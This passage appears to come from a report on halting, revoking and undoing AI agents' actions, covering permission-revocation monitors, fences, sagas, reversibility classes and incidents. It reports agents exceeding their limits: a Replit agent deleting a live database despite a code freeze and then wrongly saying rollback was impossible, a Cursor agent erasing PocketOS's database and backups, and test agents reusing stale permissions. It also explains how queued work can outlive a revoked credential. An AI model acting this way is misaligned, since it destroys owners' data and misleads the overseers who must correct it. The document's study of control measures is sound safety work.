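The delay almost disappears if the system checks current permissions immediately before each action. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built such a check for coding agents, which are AI agents that edit and run software. It was meant to address permissions that outlast their purpose. An agent may need a second file for one part of a task, and in many systems it can still change that file hours later, after it has moved on to something else.

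The monitor, called PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. An agent starts with access to a few files and can request others. If the written rules for the task allow the request, the monitor issues a handle, a reference that works only for that resource, that kind of action and that grant. It cancels the handle when a trusted event, such as a passed test, shows that this part of the work is over. The model's statement that it has finished does not count. Like the fencing tokens described earlier, each handle identifies its grant, so the monitor can recognise and refuse an old one.

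Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions completed the coding task. The agent then tried to reread a file it should no longer have had permission to read. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the comparison version allowed them all. In six scripted tests of writing through an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the comparison version carried out every one.

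Six further cases used a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In each, after the permission closed, the model received a malicious instruction to use it again to change a file, tamper with the project's version history or contact an outside computer. The version without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none. A third version showed the model more possible actions but applied the same check before executing any of them. It also blocked all six, which suggests that the check provided the protection and that hiding the options was unnecessary.

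These results are largely what the design should produce, since a monitor that refuses cancelled handles should refuse them every time. We also can't tell from six cases how often agents misuse old permissions in practice, and Santos-Grueiro does not present them as an estimate. The results do show that revocation can take effect before the next action when every action passes through the check, and that an agent can complete the same work without keeping its temporary permissions afterwards.

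However, withdrawing permissions early can keep agents from finishing their tasks. In 42 combinations of task and model profile on real software projects, agents under PORTICO completed 31, while those that kept their permissions completed all 42. Some rules ended a permission too soon or gave the agent no trusted way to get it back. The monitor in these experiments also handled only one request at a time. If it handled several at once, an action it had already approved might still take effect after the permission ended, unless it checked the permission again immediately beforehand.

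### Work that outlives its credential

Outside a controlled experiment, days may pass between approval and effect. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) identify several ways work can continue after the credential that started it is revoked.

Revoking an agent's credential does not stop a job it has already queued if the system checks the credential only when the job enters the queue. The same is true of scheduled jobs, so a nightly transfer that an agent set up in March may still run in June, after the credential has been revoked. An agent can also use its credential to obtain another for a helper, and revoking the agent's credential may not affect the helper's.

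Revoking a credential may not stop operations that are already prepared. Many services divide a change into a reservation and a confirmation. If a travel agent's software reserves forty hotel rooms and the booking service checks permission only at the reservation, the confirmations can still go through after the credential is revoked.

In all of these cases, the service confirmed permission only once. Revocation can prevent only actions that still have to pass a permission check. In the example of 100 payments, the last check happened at the same moment as the commit point, so revoking the credential worked as well as fencing the bank connection.

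At a stock exchange, the credential check and the trade can happen at different times. The exchange checks a trading program's credential when it accepts an order, which may then wait an hour for a trade. Revoking the credential during that hour does not remove the order, which has to be cancelled. Revocation may even make matters worse, because the program can no longer send cancellations itself. A firm that could only withdraw credentials would therefore not meet the European requirement for a kill function.

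Zhu and Wang construct a case in which everything appears to have stopped. An agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. All three reports are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action. Cancellation is already unreliable in some agent frameworks, but here it fails to prevent the action even though the endpoint has confirmed the cancellation.

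### Establishing that nothing is left

Zhu and Wang call the condition the controller wanted "authorization quiescence". It means that no listed service will accept another action under the withdrawn authority, and that somebody has accounted for every relevant action accepted earlier. Other work may continue, and completed actions are not undone.

Their procedure for reaching this condition begins with a root cut. The root is the original grant from which the agent's other permissions derive, and it carries a version number, or epoch. If the agent is working under epoch 7, the cut retires epoch 7 in a permanent record and moves the root to epoch 8. Nobody can then issue or extend a permission under epoch 7, but existing permissions still work wherever services accept them.

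Each provider therefore has to install its own fence, which rejects any later request that relies on epoch 7. The provider may accept the requests that arrive between the cut and the fence, but it must issue a receipt for each one showing its place in the order of events. The provider also lists any work still outstanding under the old epoch and records whether each item has ended, been rejected by the fence, been committed beforehand or moved to another valid authority.

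Messages between providers need separate treatment because one can still be in transit when both providers' queues are empty. Just after Provider A sends a message, the two can each correctly report that A has nothing left to send and that nothing has reached Provider B. The procedure therefore gives each message a unique identifier and matches its dispatch with a record of its acceptance, rejection or expiry.

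A verifier then returns one of three results:

- Quiescent means that every provider has installed its fence and all the relevant work and messages are accounted for.
- Not quiescent means that the verifier has found something specific, such as a live job or an undelivered message.
- Indeterminate means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a provider has not replied.

The verifier never changes the second or third result to the first just because time has passed. This is probably the most useful part of the scheme for someone handling an incident. If one bank has confirmed its fence and another has not replied, the owner should treat the money at the second bank as still at risk. A control panel with only "running" and "stopped" cannot record this difference.

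Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases. They compared ways of stopping a worker process that had already scheduled an action. Cancellation alone failed to prevent the action in both cases that tried it, although the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. A root cut without a fence also failed in the one case that tried it. A root cut with a fence blocked the action in both of its cases, and the fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the cut. Two cases with a missing fence or an uninformative provider correctly produced an indeterminate result.

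A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. The design isolates the effect of the fence well, because the scheduled action was the same whichever measure they applied. But the whole test ran locally, the actions were harmless records, and no bank or cloud provider took part. The researchers did not test token revocation, and the argument about its limits comes from analysing what it does.

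The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. The list of providers must include every route by which the agent's authority could have an effect, and each protected action must pass through a fence that the agent cannot bypass. Providers must report their outstanding work completely and truthfully, and their records must survive crashes. If a provider offers no fence and no reliable way to list pending work, the result may remain indeterminate indefinitely. Zhu and Wang show that no observer could resolve this, since two remote systems can look identical from outside while only one has an action waiting.

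Fixing revocation's weaknesses therefore involves adding a barrier where effects happen, which advocates of a separate stop also want. Withdrawing permissions is enough when each service checks them just before an effect becomes final. If an action has already passed its last check, the owner needs a way to cancel or block the action itself.

### Cutting off unrelated work

Revocation can also cancel too much. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise a third agent to prepare documents. If the scheduling agent's authorisation was a mistake, the company should be able to withdraw it and let the document agent keep working for billing. But many systems treat permissions as a tree and cancel everything below the point of withdrawal. This also stops the document agent's work for billing and cancels the permissions of any helpers that agent has authorised.

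Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents ought to lose authority when a company withdraws one authorisation. They draw the agents as points and each authorisation as an arrow. If G is the whole diagram, reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace a path of valid arrows back to an original source of authority. When the company withdraws arrow e, the agents that should lose authority are:

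lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

The set contains the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, the document agent still has its path through billing, so it is not in the set. The definition assumes that one valid path is enough. If the work required approval from both scheduling and billing, withdrawing either approval should end the work.

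Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had another valid source of authority. Their method always preserved that agent, while the family-tree method always cut it off. In 880 cases, the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation. Cancelling permissions only within one organisation's systems always left some agent with authority it should have lost in these cases.

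A further problem arises when someone withdraws several authorisations at once, which is most likely in an emergency. If the company withdraws both of the document agent's authorisations, a program that considers each withdrawal separately will find that the other authorisation still supports the agent, and will leave it running. In randomly generated diagrams, Liu and colleagues found that treating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. The workflows and diagrams were artificial, so these figures are weak evidence of how common either fault is in real companies. The method also does not specify how quickly news of a withdrawal travels.

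Withdrawing permissions can do considerable harm to unrelated work. AWS's procedure for revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone with a current session in that role, and AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work. If a faulty payment agent shares a role with the program that pays staff, revoking the role's sessions on payday also stops wages. To avoid this, AWS recommends using the individual user's identifier, which is possible only if the owner gave each agent a separate identity beforehand.

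Restoring access also takes time. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it and Exchange takes 35 to 40. An administrator who disables an account by mistake and re-enables it within seconds may still cut someone off from email for over half an hour. Administrators who know this have a reason to hesitate before revoking access, and a faulty agent can keep acting while they do.

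### Stop authority and revocation compared

Stop authority is the recognised power to order a system to halt. Revocation withdraws the system's permissions, and the power to do this may belong to a different person. On AWS, an administrator needs the PutRolePolicy permission to revoke a role's sessions. That permission also allows its holder to attach rules that grant access, so a night operator who receives it to stop an agent could also give the agent more access. A control that can only halt the agent does not carry this risk, so a company can safely give it to more people.

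Stopping an agent and revoking its permissions require different evidence. An operator who sees payments going to the wrong accounts has enough reason to stop the agent, even without knowing whether the cause is a thief, a software fault or a bad list of bank details. To revoke permissions properly, the operator has to find the right credential, the others derived from it and the unrelated work that depends on them. It is usually better to stop the agent first and then work this out.

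Whether to stop the system or revoke its credential first depends on what went wrong. If a trading program is faulty, the firm should block new orders and cancel the waiting ones before it revokes the credential, unless its cancelling function has a separate one. Revocation should come first, or at the same time as the stop, if the credential was stolen, because the thief may be using it somewhere the firm's stop does not reach.

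Revocation differs most sharply from an emergency stop in how the system resumes. An emergency stop holds until somebody deliberately resets it, but if a revocation affects only existing sessions, the program may be able to sign in again and resume without anyone's approval. An owner who uses revocation as an emergency stop also needs to block new credentials until someone has found the fault.

| | Stop authority | Revocation |
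|---|---|---|
| Object | A system's activity | A permission or credential |
| Effect on actions under way | Halts or cancels those that someone can still prevent | Blocks only those that must still pass a permission check |
| Evidence needed to act | Reasonable suspicion that harm is occurring or close | Knowledge of which permissions to withdraw, and often a ground set by policy or contract |
| Who may hold the power | Anyone the organisation designates, including people who cannot change permissions | Usually the person who granted the permission or an administrator |
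| Duration | Until a deliberate reset | Until someone grants access again, or only for existing sessions |
| How operation resumes | A reset, followed by a separate command to start | A new grant, credential or sign-in, which software may sometimes obtain by itself |

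## The case for reversible actions, and how much can be restored

Even if the owner in the example of 100 payments stopped the agent, revoked its credential and fenced the bank connection all at once, 30 payments would still go to the wrong accounts. Stopping a system prevents only the harm it has yet to do. The harm already done depends mostly on how long people take to notice the fault, which may be much longer than the stop takes to work. If an agent corrupts ten customer records an hour and nobody notices for a week, it will have corrupted 1,680 records, and it hardly matters whether the stop then takes a second or a minute.

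The case for building systems that take reversible actions wherever possible is that a late stop does far less harm if the owner can restore the records. A spending limit or a permission check blocks only what its designer thought to prohibit, but restoring an earlier copy works even if nobody predicted the cause, whether it was a software fault, a thief or a badly worded instruction.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) make the general argument in *Revisable by Design*. They sort an agent's actions into those that leave the outside world unchanged, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that have no remedy. The class of a mistaken action sets the minimum effort needed to put things right, and greater intelligence doesn't reduce it, since even a better planner cannot unsend an email. That effort falls only if someone changes the tools, for instance by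 adding a cancellation function to a booking service, or reorders the work so that irreversible steps come last.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, but engineers can use it to decide where to put their effort. Zhai and colleagues also ran 1,008 trials in which a user changed the instructions partway through a task. An agent that went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action did work as good as one that started over, and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and had correct reversibility labels, which most real tools lack.

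### Keeping the earlier state

The simplest way to make a change reversible is to keep what it replaces. A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. If a company takes one at midnight and an agent damages a table at 3 p.m., restoring the snapshot repairs the table but loses 15 hours of everybody's work. A version history keeps every past version of each record or file, so the owner can restore only the damaged items. But a version history takes more storage, and somebody has to work out which items the agent changed.

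Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose a version of this for a shell, a program through which people give commands to a computer. Users would type requests in ordinary language, and an AI model would turn them into code. Before a command changes a file, NaSh sets the old version aside. Other programs can use the changed file immediately, but the user can still restore the old version days later, unless somebody has discarded it, usually to free disk space.

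Instead of keeping old versions, a system can hold the new version apart until the user accepts it. Other programs can't see the change until then, and accepting it ends the chance to undo. Gyawali and colleagues prefer to keep the old versions because people who didn't write the code may take a long time to notice what it did wrong. NaSh is a design sketch that covers only files on one computer. It blocks calls to outside services unless the user allows them, because such calls are hard to undo.

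Restoring an old copy can cause new problems. If a company deletes a customer's details at their request on Tuesday and restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, the details come back. The company therefore needs a separate record of deletions to reapply after a restore. An earlier version of a program may also be no safer than the current one. In 2012, Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code from its servers.

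### Releasing in stages and committing late

Another approach limits how much there is to restore. In a staged release, a change goes to a small group first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. A program rewriting 100,000 customer addresses might do 100, wait a day, then do 1,000. If it dropped the flat numbers from the first batch, the company has 100 addresses to repair. The method works only if the fault appears during the wait, so an error that shows up only in the month-end accounts will pass through every stage.

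Delayed commitment moves the commit point later. Suppose the agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds sends its instructions to a holding service, which passes each one to the bank after an hour. If the owner discovers the wrong bank details after 45 minutes, the agent has issued 270 payments and the owner can cancel them all. If the owner discovers them after two hours, 360 payments have gone to the bank and 360 can still be cancelled. Suppliers also wait an extra hour for payment, which probably matters little for invoices, but a one-hour hold would be useless for a trading program.

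As with a separate stop, the agent must not be able to override the delay.

### Sagas

Many tasks involve several organisations, none of which can restore the others' records. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle long tasks of this kind, which they called a saga. They were working on databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same records, so a saga divides it into short steps, each of which becomes final on its own.

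The software blog *A curious mind* describes a procedure in which each step, T1 to Tn, has its own compensating step, C1 to Cn. If step Ti fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order, from C(i−1) to C1. For example, if a shop reserves an item and the customer then fails a credit check, the shop returns the item to stock.

Suppose a program books a trip in three steps: a hotel for £300 (T1), a flight for £400 (T2) and a hire car for £100 (T3). All three bookings succeed. Before the program confirms the trip, a check finds that the dates are a week late, so the program starts to undo everything. It cancels the car (C3) and gets the £100 back. It then sends the airline a request to cancel the flight (C2), but the airline's server doesn't respond.

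If a program sends an airline a cancellation request and gets no reply, it can't determine whether the cancellation failed or only the reply was lost. If it resends the request, the airline might pay the refund twice unless it can recognise the repeat. Each compensating action therefore needs a unique identifier that stays the same on every attempt.

Meanwhile, the hotel allows free cancellation only until 6 pm. Strict reverse order would have the program finish with the airline first. Cancelling the hotel doesn't depend on cancelling the flight here, so the program can safely go ahead. If the two were a package, cancelling the hotel might change the price of the flight, and the order would matter. The customer's loss depends on what the program does and on what the airline eventually decides:

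| What happens after C2 fails | Flight | Hotel | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program waits, and the airline accepts at 8 pm | Refunded | Too late to cancel | £300 |
| The program cancels the hotel and keeps trying, and the airline accepts at 8 pm | Refunded | Refunded | Nothing |
| The program cancels the hotel and keeps trying, but the airline refuses | Still booked | Refunded | £400 |
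| The program gives up | Still booked | Still booked | £700 |

If the airline refuses, the saga has no further step to run, so a person has to decide whether to pay for a change of date, argue with the airline or accept the loss. The system should therefore be able to assign the trip to a named person and record it as "partly compensated", because "cancelled" would hide the £400.

*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains that within a single database, the database system guarantees that a saga either finishes or is compensated. Nobody can guarantee that across an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm. *Automated Compensation*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, advises designers to save the information each compensation will need and to make sure that it can run. For the trip, this means storing each booking reference before moving to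 the next step and choosing a refundable fare. The compensations also need their own credential, and any fence has to let them through, or an emergency stop would block them.

Even a saga that compensates every step does not return the world to its earlier state. If the program booked the last room in a hotel, the next customer will have gone elsewhere, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that customer back.

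### Preparing the inverse before the action

A reversing step often needs information that the action destroys. Once a program has deleted a database, no command can work out what was in it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore require every tool that changes a system to have three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs just before the change and saves whatever the reversal will need. For a database deletion, it copies out the database's structure and all its rows.
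2. *Exec* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* is a complete script that restores the earlier state from the saved material, without any help from the AI model.

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent so that several agents could work on one system at the same time. When two changes happen in the wrong order, the software reverses one and applies it again. An owner who has stopped a faulty agent could use the same reversal scripts to undo the agent's changes. The method also seems practical for ordinary operations work. Over 71 tasks on a test cloud system, an AI tool-builder made 12 tools that changed the system, and it found a workable reversal for each.

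CoAgent deletes its saved copies when the agent's session commits, so someone who discovers a fault the next morning has nothing to restore from. To use the method for emergencies, an owner would have to keep the copies for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed.

Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed, so CoAgent refuses these actions until every agent earlier in a fixed order has committed its work. This prevents an agent from paying an invoice based on a figure that another agent is about to correct, but CoAgent doesn't check whether the figure is right.

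### Undo as a way to try again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used undo to make an AI repair system safer. STRATUS looks after cloud services, and it has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a repair. Before each attempt, it records the state of the service. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands, and STRATUS compares how bad things are before and after. The measure of severity is a weighted sum:

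severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service commitments + w3 × unhealthy machines

If severity is higher after a repair than before it, or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. Severity may rise temporarily during a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, it rises from 12 to 18 while machines are out of use, then falls to 9, so the repair is kept. In another, it rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the repair, which returns severity to 15.

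STRATUS rejects any command that has no corresponding undo, or replaces it with one that has an undo. When the repair agent tries to delete a file, for example, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo contributed by removing it. They used 13 repair problems and the same model, GPT-4o, throughout:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
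|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, because each bad repair made the next one harder. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and current models would probably solve more of them on the first try. The comparison is still good evidence that undo is useful for more than limiting damage, since the versions with and without it both made repeated attempts.

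STRATUS protects only against damage that its severity measure detects. If a repair deleted last year's orders without setting off an alert, severity would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. This protection also depends on only one agent changing the system at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a command affects an outside party or an application's own data.

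### How many actions are reversible

An owner needs a way to classify an agent's actions to decide which ones it can safely take alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five classes and suggests a policy for each. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act alone | Reading a file |
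| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing who has access to a system |
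| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation | Never act alone | Sending a document to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, in an accessible history or a copy made beforehand.
- The person or program responsible can write that state back without needing anyone else.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

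A log that lists every change may meet the first condition without letting the owner restore anything. Under the last condition, deleting a public post does not count as restoration, because people may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, which can change something, they judged 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These counts don't measure how often agents use each kind of tool.

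The count of 31 restorable tools may be too high. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and rated 148. The ratings matched the original labels in 75 cases and were more pessimistic in 67. All 31 were in the sample, and Sufi kept only one of them in R1. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them, so the review can't establish which labels are correct. It does show that two reasonable readings of "restorable" can lead to very different labels, often because of disagreement over whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

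Waghmare and Sufi tested classification on recorded agent runs and found that it did not reduce how often people had to approve harmless actions. A simple rule that asked before every change would have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs 1,895 times, and their system would have interrupted them 1,904 times. Saving copies of files automatically would have removed only one interruption. Their system caught the harmful action in all 29 of the attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but the entire difference came from the system treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

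A stricter policy is to block every action that lacks a way back. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with a hand-written list of which actions reverse which. Before an agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(step 1, step 2, …, step n)

POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. If any step scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0, as it does for steps scored 1, 0.9 and 0.

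Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but the strongest models generally did worse, and one model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, but not how much harm POLAR prevented. They show that a blanket ban on irreversible actions can make agents worse at their tasks, probably because some customers want such an action.

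Researchers who study agents have paid little attention to recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues conclude that undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer still. Their collection is selective and consists of research, so it may miss recovery tools that companies have.

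### Work done after the mistake

Restoring an earlier state can destroy whatever people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes followed by a change from someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same in all four versions of the file:

| Later change | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the versions |
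|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state. The usual test of a restoration would count this as a complete success, even though it deleted the other person's row.

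The result was worse in Git, a system that programmers use to record versions of their files. After the agent recorded a version containing a mistake, a colleague added a later one. The standard command for undoing the latest version then removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's mistake in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking first whether the agent's version was still the latest prevented this, because if it wasn't, the decision was left to a person.

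A command that undoes a change to a single database value can include a check that the value hasn't changed again since. Suppose an agent changes a price from £50 to £5. The undo command should set the price back to £50 only if it is still £5. If a manager has since changed it to £45, the command does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi found that conditional commands of this kind worked as intended, including when someone had changed a different row. They made the changes one after another, so the experiments don't show what happens if somebody edits a record during the undo.

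The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more changes will be made after it. This weakens the claim that reversibility makes a late stop easy to recover from. After ten minutes the owner can often restore everything, but after a month most of the effort will go into separating the agent's changes from other people's.

### Three recoveries

Agents now cause this kind of damage during routine work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud systems, cites a study that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents, 326 of them rated high or critical severity. More than 65 percent arose during bug fixing or setup.

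In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. According to his posts, as reported by Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to protect the live system. The agent deleted the system's database anyway, so the freeze evidently didn't block its access.

Lemkin asked the agent whether the data could be restored. It replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and wrote on 19 July, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, but the article repeats the agent's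 mistaken claim that the changes could not be rolled back.

If an owner had believed the agent, they might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was available all along. People need to be able to see a list of restore points without asking the system that caused the damage, and to know what a restoration will remove. According to a description of Replit's feature quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers the whole development environment, including edits to the program, so recovering the database could also discard good work.

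PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups of the storage volume that held it, with a single command to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

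Railway's system wiped the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, so the agent did not have to find or break into them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident record, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

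Those backups could have restored damaged data, but only if the volume was still in place. A copy held by another provider, under a credential the agent did not have, would have survived the deletion. Railway could also have delayed the commit point by hiding a deleted volume for three days before erasing it, which would have let Crane reverse the command.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 involved no AI agent and destroyed little data, but recovery was still slow. The company makes Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows. By CrowdStrike's account, it released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but did not repair those already affected, which Microsoft estimated at 8.5 million.

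CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready, but the crashed computers often could not download it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so they would read the faulty file and crash again before the new one arrived. CrowdStrike advised customers to try restarting in case the download finished in time. If that failed, somebody had to start each computer in a special recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Encrypted disks also required a recovery key, and a company that kept its keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

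Repairing one computer took only minutes, but a company with 5,000 crashed laptops and 20 technicians, each taking 15 minutes per laptop, would need more than 62 hours of continuous work. CrowdStrike later committed to releasing such files in stages. This helps only if whoever monitors the first stage treats missing reports as a warning, because a crashed computer cannot report an error.

### Conditions for relying on restoration

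A clinic can let an agent rearrange its appointments freely, and count on undoing the agent's mistakes, only if four things are true.

A clinic can restore an appointment that an automated agent has changed only if it saved the earlier version. The software should save each appointment before the agent changes it and refuse the change if the save fails. If staff usually find errors within two weeks, one week is too short a time to keep the saved versions.

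The agent must not be able to destroy the backups. The clinic has to deny it permission to delete them, and also check that deleting the calendar, or closing the account that holds it, would leave the backups intact.

Staff must be able to restore the calendar system when it is down. They need the backup, its password and the instructions stored outside that system, and they need to have practised a restoration.

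Finally, no outside party must already be relying on the change. This is the hardest condition for the clinic to meet, because the calendar texts patients when an appointment moves. If the agent moves 200 appointments by mistake, the clinic can restore the calendar in a minute, but 200 patients now have the wrong time. The clinic can send a second text, but some patients will miss it, and a patient who has already swapped a work shift may not be able to swap back.

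Holding the texts for an hour would give staff time to catch the mistake while it affects only the calendar. Once the texts go out, the clinic has to compensate patients, not just restore records. It could reasonably let the agent move appointments by itself but require a person to approve any batch of more than, say, twenty texts.

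## The case for a system that halts itself

Suppose somebody cuts the power to the clinic's agent while it is moving those 200 appointments. It has moved 83, and it has given up the 84th patient's old slot without booking a new one. Sixty texts are still queued. The staff will have to work this out from the calendar and the phone company's records, and until they do, the 84th patient has no appointment. If the agent had halted itself, it could have booked the new slot, held the texts and recorded where it left off.

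An abrupt stop can itself cause harm, and often only the system has the information needed to avoid it. Even an escalator can injure its riders by stopping suddenly, as Perez points out. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system in a way that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", but an outsider may not know what that state is. If a delivery drone develops a fault over a town, its software has the battery level, the wind speed and a map of nearby flat roofs, while a person with a stop button may see only the drone's position on a screen.

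A system can also react sooner than its owner. A payment agent that halts itself after the bank rejects three payments in a row will stop before anyone opens the first error message.

All of this assumes that the system's information is correct, and a system that needs stopping may well be one whose information is wrong.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 is the best-known case of a stop that made things worse. Operators were running a test at low power, with the reactor unstable and its automatic shutdown systems disabled. At 01:23:40, according to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button on the foreman's instructions. This sent control rods into the core, which should have reduced the power by absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast.

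The rods had graphite tips, which displaced water as they entered the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the first effect was a brief rise in power, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Fuel then ruptured and the pressure climbed. The reactor's 1,000-tonne support plate came loose and jammed the rods only halfway down, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

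Specialists still disagree about how much of the surge the rods caused. Another account is that the pumps were slowing down, water at the bottom of the core began to boil, and the steam was enough to set off the runaway. In *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, D'Angelo (1997) simulated the moments after the button was pressed. The simulation confirmed an earlier calculation of the rods' effect in the first seconds but could not explain the high-power signals.

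The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safety advisers at first emphasised the operators' conduct at Chernobyl. In *The Chernobyl accident* (1992), they shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. The IAEA attributes this shift to new Soviet studies of the physics.

Chernobyl is good evidence that an emergency stop can be dangerous in the conditions that prompt someone to use it, but weaker evidence for letting a system halt itself. An automatic trip would have inserted the same control rods, and the reactor's controls offered no gentler way to reach a safe state. The rods needed a different design, and the operators needed to leave more of them in the core. The equivalent mistake in software is to test a kill command only on an idle program, then use it for the first time on one that is halfway through rewriting a ledger.

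### Pulling over

Automated driving relies more on the system to stop itself. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. The standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At the higher levels, the car has to reach this condition without human help. Depending on what has failed, it might brake in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or drive back to its depot.

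On a motorway, it makes sense for an automated car to control its own stop. If a remote operator just cuts the drive, the car may come to rest in the fast lane with lorries behind it. The car's sensors can show whether the shoulder is clear now, while the operator's video may be a second old, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres in that time.

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise said in a recall notice the next month that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and that it was programmed to respond to those by pulling out of traffic.

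Pulling over is usually more careful than staying in place, but it depends on correctly identifying what has happened, and the software had misread the crash. If the car had stayed where it was, the woman would not have been dragged. An outside operator could hardly have helped, because the sequence took only seconds.

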